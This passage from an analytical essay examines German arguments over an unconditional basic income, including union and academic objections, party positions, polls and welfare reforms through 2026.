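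Even so, the German result counts against part of Schneider's argument. He expected a full-time worker with €1,000 of outside money to drop from 40 hours to 24, but the recipients got €1,200 and did not work noticeably less. The time limit may explain some of the difference. Three years of payments add up to €43,200, or only €90 a month over forty working years, so a far-sighted recipient had little reason to cut back. But if people valued free time as highly as Schneider assumed, at least some would probably have used those three years to work part-time. His prediction for a permanent, tax-funded scheme remains untested, and the lower reward for work is still a good reason to expect people to work somewhat less.

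### Whether automation would remove the jobs

Schneider also rejected the claim that digitisation would leave too few jobs for everyone. He attributed it to the head of Siemens and to business leaders at Davos, and did not mention Höttges. He argued that technology had always destroyed jobs but had never reduced total employment. People could easily list the work a machine would take over, but found it much harder to imagine the jobs that would follow.

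ver.di made the same case with current figures. In 2017 the number of people in work and the amount of paid work were both rising, while productivity was growing more slowly than in the past. The slow productivity growth is telling, because if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should have been rising quickly.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that work is about to run out, but Höttges had not claimed that. The upheaval he expected can happen even while total employment grows. If a bank closes its branches while hospitals are hiring, a 55-year-old cashier may still be out of work for a year.

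Total employment in Germany grew from just under 44 million in 2016 to about 46 million in 2024, partly because more women, older people and immigrants had taken jobs. Neither robots nor the demographic decline that worried Sattelberger had reduced the total. Employment growth stalled in 2025 and unemployment passed three million that summer, but a long slump in German industry, rather than AI, could explain much of that.

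Schneider judged the technology much less well. He dismissed artificial intelligence as a large increase in storage capacity, and machine learning as an inflated name for applying rules of thumb mechanically. He expected people to concentrate on creative and social tasks, which he thought machines would not manage in the foreseeable future. Language models now write software, draft reports and hold long conversations. This makes the past a weaker guide than he thought, because earlier machines left people a large range of mental work to move into.

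Research on AI's effects on jobs had mixed results in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson, whose prediction of a "labor light economy" Sattelberger had listed among the gloomy scenarios, studied American payroll records with two colleagues at Stanford. They found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers had not. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or working hours. Both studies covered systems much weaker than those of late 2026, so the Danish result in particular may not last.

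Höttges has remained an optimist, and in September 2026 he warned an audience in Cologne against pessimism about AI, according to n-tv's *Telekom-Chef warnt vor Pessimismus bei KI* (2026). Karsten Wildberger, the digital minister, had told a BDA event that summer that he expected people to be replaced by others who use AI, rather than by machines. Employees who lose their jobs this way would still need an income while they learn to use the software.

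## Unions, welfare scholars, parties and voters

Like Höttges, Germany's union leaders expected many workers to need new skills, but they opposed a basic income. DW's *Unions say 'no' to basic income* (2018) quoted two of them on the eve of Labour Day. Reiner Hoffmann, head of the union federation DGB, said that giving people a "standstill reward" because nobody could offer them decent jobs any more was no solution. Jörg Hofmann of IG Metall said people were not happy sitting at home doing nothing.

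Neither man mentioned an executive in the remarks that DW printed, and the unions rarely dealt with Höttges himself. ver.di represents Telekom's staff, but its December 2017 summary, from the department of its chairman, Frank Bsirske, names no business leader. At IG Metall, Smolenski and colleagues chose Kaeser as their example. Ralf Krämer, who worked on economic policy at ver.di, came closest to answering Höttges. In *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen – Soziale Alternative oder Illusion?*, Krämer (2018) wrote that the board members of Siemens, Telekom and SAP who favoured a basic income probably had a neoliberal model in mind. He was guessing, since Höttges had not said which benefits he would abolish. Höttges also wanted to tax profits, whereas Krämer's neoliberal models rely on value added tax and other taxes that everyone pays.

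### From a state guarantee to lower wages

The unions' main objection was that employers would use a basic income to cut wages. Daniel Kreutz, a former Green member of the state parliament in North Rhine-Westphalia, gave the most complete version of this argument, without naming Höttges. Kreutz (2018) wrote in *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen?* that Germans expect a full-time wage to cover at least the cost of living, and that the minimum wage rests on this expectation. He argued that once the state guaranteed everyone's living costs, nobody could reasonably ask an employer to cover them again. Employers would therefore cut pay by the amount of the basic income, and unions could do little about it as long as their members' total income did not fall. Kreutz called the result a wage subsidy for all (*Kombilohn*).

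Lower wages would also mean lower contributions to social insurance. If a basic income of €1,000 a month reduced an employee's monthly wage from €3,000 to €2,000, contributions at 40 percent of the wage, shared equally with the employer, would fall from €1,200 to €800.

| Per month, before income tax | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross wage | €3,000 | €2,000 | −€1,000 |
| Employer's total cost | €3,600 | €2,400 | −€1,200 |
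| Social insurance contributions | €1,200 | €800 | −€400 |
| Employee's income, including basic income | €2,400 | €2,600 | +€200 |

Pensions, sick pay and unemployment benefits would shrink along with the contributions, because they depend on earlier wages. Kreutz conceded that the basic income could make up for part of this. But medical treatment costs the same whatever the patient earns, so the state would have to support health and long-term care insurance from taxes. Employers do not have to pay half of those taxes.

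In this example the state has to raise €1,400, made up of €1,000 for the basic income and €400 for the missing contributions. This equals what the employer saves and the employee gains together. If the whole €1,400 came from profits, the employee would stay €200 ahead. If it came from the employee, her income would fall to €1,200, half of what she had before. Kreutz therefore thought that the funding mattered more for social justice than the payment itself. He doubted that any government would tax away the employers' savings as quickly as they arose.

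### How certain the pay cut is

Kreutz went too far in considering the fall in wages logically unavoidable. Wages have no separate portion for living costs that an employer can remove. In Baden-Württemberg's metal industry, the lowest agreed monthly wage in 2017 was €2,299 and the wage for the benchmark grade was €3,107, according to Smolenski and colleagues. A firm that cut the benchmark wage by €1,000 would lose staff to any competitor that cut it by €800. Krämer himself wrote that wages depend on productivity, past union struggles, and supply and demand.

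Supporters of a basic income gave the unions reason for suspicion. Kreutz quoted a network of pro-basic-income businesses, which stated on its website that the payment would replace the base of existing incomes and give people with earnings no extra money. Werner had said much the same. These statements show what some employers hoped for, but employers cannot set wages alone.

Krämer had a better reason to expect lower pay, at least at the bottom of the labour market. He pointed out that typical side jobs pay badly because people who take them already have something to live on. Hartz IV limited this effect by taking most of a recipient's earnings. In 2017 someone with a €450 side job kept only €170 of it. With a basic income and a flat tax of 50 percent, the same person would keep €225, and the employer could cut the wage to €340 while still leaving them €170. More people would probably want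 such jobs, which would push pay down.

The minimum wage would prevent most of this if it survived. Kreutz thought the minimum wage would lose its purpose, and that even one euro an hour might be enough to make work worthwhile. But parliament would have to lower the minimum wage, so his argument depends on a prediction about what parliament would do.

Left-wing supporters wanted to rule out such a cut from the start. BAG Grundeinkommen, a working group in Die Linke, proposed what it called an emancipatory basic income. Kreutz put it at €1,080 a month from the age of 16 and half that for younger children. These supporters wanted to keep social insurance, the minimum wage and employment rights. They expected wages for unpleasant jobs to rise, because nobody would have to take one.

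Kreutz replied that people who lived on a basic income alone would still be at the bottom of society. He argued that most would want more and would go on competing for too few jobs, so only those content with very little could refuse work. He is probably right that few people would want to live this way for decades, but a cleaner who can get by for even three months while she looks for a better job is in a stronger position than one who faces a benefit cut if she turns down the first offer.

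The effect on wages is therefore unclear. Payments encourage people who keep a side job to accept low wages, but they also support people who refuse such work, which has the opposite effect. Employers' economists had predicted that many people would stop working, which would make labour scarcer and raise pay. The German pilot could not settle this question, because no employer had reason to change its pay scales for 107 recipients spread across the country.

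### What unions feared for themselves

The DGB was also worried about collective bargaining. Kai Lindemann, who worked for the federation's executive, argued that a basic income lets people escape bad working conditions individually instead of changing them together. In *Das Grundeinkommen* (2018), he called this a quiet departure from collective agreements. He feared that unions would have less to negotiate over, including training and working hours, while employers would face little more than higher staff turnover.

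Lindemann noticed that supporters of a basic income and unions often wanted the same things, such as time away from work. In February 2018 IG Metall had won many metalworkers the right to reduce their week to 28 hours for up to two years. This helps people with secure jobs under a union agreement, but not someone who delivers parcels on a short contract. Lindemann admitted that young people in such insecure jobs might see a basic income as their only way out.

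Smolenski and colleagues feared that governments would stop helping people back into work once everyone had a basic income. They read Kaeser's remark about those who could not keep up as a hint that this would happen and that the payment would become a holding pool for people no longer wanted in the economy. They also quoted a January 2018 article by Anke Hassel, director of the DGB-linked research institute WSI. She wrote that low-skilled women might give up badly paid part-time jobs and that the housewife marriage was becoming possible again. In Böckler Impuls' *Die Mittelschicht wird zahlen* (2017), she also argued that the middle class would pay for a basic income.

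Höttges hoped that a basic income would bring more respect for unpaid care. Kreutz rejected this kind of argument with a deliberately crude example. A woman who looks after her children and her mother-in-law would get the same payment as her unemployed husband watching television, so she would hardly see it as recognition of her work. But she would have €1,000 of her own, which would make it easier to leave him.

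In its summary, ver.di warned that the basic income movement could become a "Trojan horse" for a radical form of neoliberalism. Krämer argued that generous models cost too much to have any chance, while cheap ones would abolish pensions and health insurance to save money. He thought even the cheap ones rather unlikely, because the constitution protects pension claims much like property, and he expected the switch to take at least 40 years. He saw the danger in a gradual series of cuts in that direction.

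### Butterwegge's reply to Höttges

Christoph Butterwegge, a poverty researcher in Cologne, was one of the few critics who quoted Höttges by name. In *Keine Gerechtigkeit für niemand* (2018), he cited the December 2015 *Die Zeit* interview and took it to imply that paid work was coming to an end. Like Schneider, he replied that earlier technology had not ended paid work, though Höttges had not predicted its end.

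Butterwegge proposed that, if machines did take over a growing share of production, employers could pay social insurance contributions on everything their company earns instead of on wages alone. Höttges also wanted to draw more money from profits, so the two men were closer on funding than Butterwegge's tone suggests. They disagreed about whether the money should strengthen the existing system or replace part of it.

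IG Metall answered the automation argument with studies of the labour market. Smolenski and colleagues reported that 42 percent of German employees worked in occupations that computers could probably take over. When researchers looked at the tasks people performed, only 12 percent of jobs were at high risk, because most jobs include something that is hard to automate. Another 31 percent would change considerably. The union concluded that workers needed training and paid time off for it. Jörg Hofmann was less sure about the number of jobs, and told reporters a month later that it was an open question whether digitisation would destroy more than it created.

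Butterwegge himself argued that a basic income is unfair because it pays a billionaire the same as a woman with several jobs, whereas a just welfare state treats unequal cases unequally. The billionaire is a weak example unless the money comes from a consumption tax like Werner's, because with an income tax he would pay far more in extra tax than he received. Differences in need are a more serious problem. Krämer noted that housing cost a single Hartz IV recipient an average of €170 a month in the Bavarian district of Kelheim and €467 in Miesbach. After rent, a payment of €1,000 would leave €830 in Kelheim and €533 in Miesbach.

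In *Bedingungslos neoliberal* (2017), Butterwegge added that €1,000 a month for everyone would barely reduce relative poverty, because he expected the poverty line, which is 60 percent of the median income, to rise with the payments. He was roughly right about single people, for whom the line was about €1,064 in 2016. But the line for a couple with two young children was about €2,230, and they would receive €3,000 even if each child got only half the adult amount. In addition, the line would rise only if people with middle incomes gained from the scheme, and Butterwegge himself argued that the middle class would lose under Straubhaar's plan.

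Kreutz and Butterwegge preferred to improve existing benefits. Kreutz wanted to raise Hartz IV and abolish the cuts for people who broke the rules, which he said would come close to an unconditional basic income for those in need. This would be far cheaper than a basic income for everyone and would not affect wages in the same way. But it would not address Höttges's complaint that people who had worked all their lives had to ask for help, because they would still have to prove they needed it.

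### The parties in 2016 and 2017

The Social Democratic labour minister, Andrea Nahles, held a similar position to the unions. In November 2016 she published a white paper on the future of work, *Arbeiten 4.0*, in which her ministry rejected a basic income. She wanted unemployment insurance to pay for advice and training before people lost their jobs. She also proposed a personal account with a starting credit that young adults could later spend on training, starting a business or taking time off. Like a basic income, the account would go to everyone without a means test, but the state would decide what the money was for.

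None of the parties that entered parliament in September 2017 promised to introduce an unconditional basic income.

| Party | Position in the 2017 election |
|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | full employment by 2025, no basic income |
| SPD | against, with longer unemployment benefit for people in training |
| AfD | no basic income |
| FDP | a "liberal citizen's income" that merges benefits but keeps conditions |
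| Die Linke | undecided, with a minimum benefit of €1,050 free of sanctions |
| Greens | open to the idea, wanted a trial |

The SPD's plan was the most direct alternative to the basic income Höttges had suggested. People would have received unemployment benefit while they trained, without using up their normal entitlement. This would have supported them between jobs at a small fraction of the cost, but it offered nothing to someone who wanted to care for a parent or start a company.

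The idea had a longer history among the Greens. Supporters pointed out in a conference motion, *Auf dem Weg zum bedingungslosen Grundeinkommen für eine gerechte Gesellschaft*, that the party had already called in its 2013 manifesto for a parliamentary inquiry into basic income.

Die Linke was openly divided. Its co-leader Katja Kipping was one of the best-known supporters of a basic income in German politics, but Butterwegge, the party's candidate for federal president in February 2017, opposed it. Those who agreed with him thought the party should fight for better wages and benefits instead. The argument lasted until 2022, when about 57 percent of members voting in a ballot chose to add a basic income to the party's programme.

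In Schleswig-Holstein, a basic income even made it into a coalition agreement. According to Butterwegge, the CDU, Greens and FDP agreed in June 2017 to set up a "future laboratory" (*Zukunftslabor*), where experts would assess new models such as a citizen's income, a basic income or a reform of social insurance. Each party could find its preferred model on the list, and the agreement did not commit any of them to paying a basic income.

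The Berlin mayor, Michael Müller of the SPD, caused more confusion with his "solidarity basic income" (*solidarisches Grundeinkommen*), which attracted wide attention in spring 2018. He wanted to offer long-term unemployed people permanent public-service jobs paying at least the minimum wage. Berlin started a trial with 1,000 such jobs in 2019. People had to work for the money, and anyone who declined a job stayed on Hartz IV. Lindemann rightly called the plan a labour-market measure, and Kreutz suspected that Müller had chosen the name because the idea was in fashion.

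### A popular idea with few votes

In October and November 2017 the market research company Splendid Research asked 1,024 people in Germany about an unconditional basic income. After reading a definition, 58 percent were in favour. Support reached 64 percent when the definition stressed the advantages and fell to 46 percent when it stressed the drawbacks. The 18-point gap suggests many people had no firm opinion. Lindemann noted that many of them knew little or nothing about the different models and their funding. Smolenski and colleagues objected that the survey had not asked people to weigh a basic income against the social insurance they already had.

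Bündnis Grundeinkommen, a party whose only issue was basic income, won 97,539 votes, or 0.2 percent, at the federal election a few weeks before the survey. If 58 percent of voters favoured a basic income, fewer than one in 250 of them voted for the party.

The result is a poor measure of how popular a basic income was. A party needs 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament by party list, so most supporters of a basic income would have expected a vote for Bündnis Grundeinkommen to be wasted. They also had their opinions on refugees, rents and pensions to weigh. Asked about accompanying reforms, the party replied in its *Wahlprüfsteine zur Bundestagswahl 2017* (2017) that introducing a basic income was its only aim. Voters could not tell from this answer whether they would keep their state pensions.

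Hamburg held a clearer test on 12 October 2025, when the city voted on whether to run a three-year basic income trial with about 2,000 residents. This time people could support the idea without giving up their choice of government. Around 63 percent voted against the trial. Some of them may have liked a basic income but seen no point in paying for another experiment, so the vote is not an exact measure of support for the idea. It does suggest that the 58 percent figure from 2017 was a poor guide to what people would accept once they had to pay for it.

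### What governments did instead

Federal governments followed the unions' advice on training more closely than Höttges's suggestion. From 2019 the employment agency could pay a larger share of companies' costs for retraining staff whose jobs were changing because of new technology. The state also began to subsidise jobs for people who had been unemployed for many years. When the pandemic closed theatres and concert halls in 2020, many self-employed artists lost their income and a basic income became popular again. Hoffmann (2020), in *Faire Arbeit statt bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*, still called for fair work instead.

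Hartz IV became less strict for a while. In November 2019 the Constitutional Court ruled that, under the existing rules, job centres could not cut the standard payment by more than 30 percent when someone refused work. In January 2023 a coalition of the SPD, Greens and FDP replaced Hartz IV with the *Bürgergeld*, or citizen's income. A single adult received €502 a month plus housing costs, and could keep up to €40,000 in savings during the first year. People who trained for a qualification got an extra €150 a month. Despite its name, the new benefit still depended on need and on a willingness to work.

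In 2026 a coalition of the CDU/CSU and SPD replaced the Bürgergeld with a stricter basic benefit (*Grundsicherung*). Job centres can again withdraw the whole standard payment from people who persistently refuse work, and savings are no longer protected in the first year. An employee who has paid contributions for thirty years and exhausts her unemployment insurance now has to use up savings above an age-based limit before she can claim the benefit, which is close to the treatment Höttges objected to in 2016.
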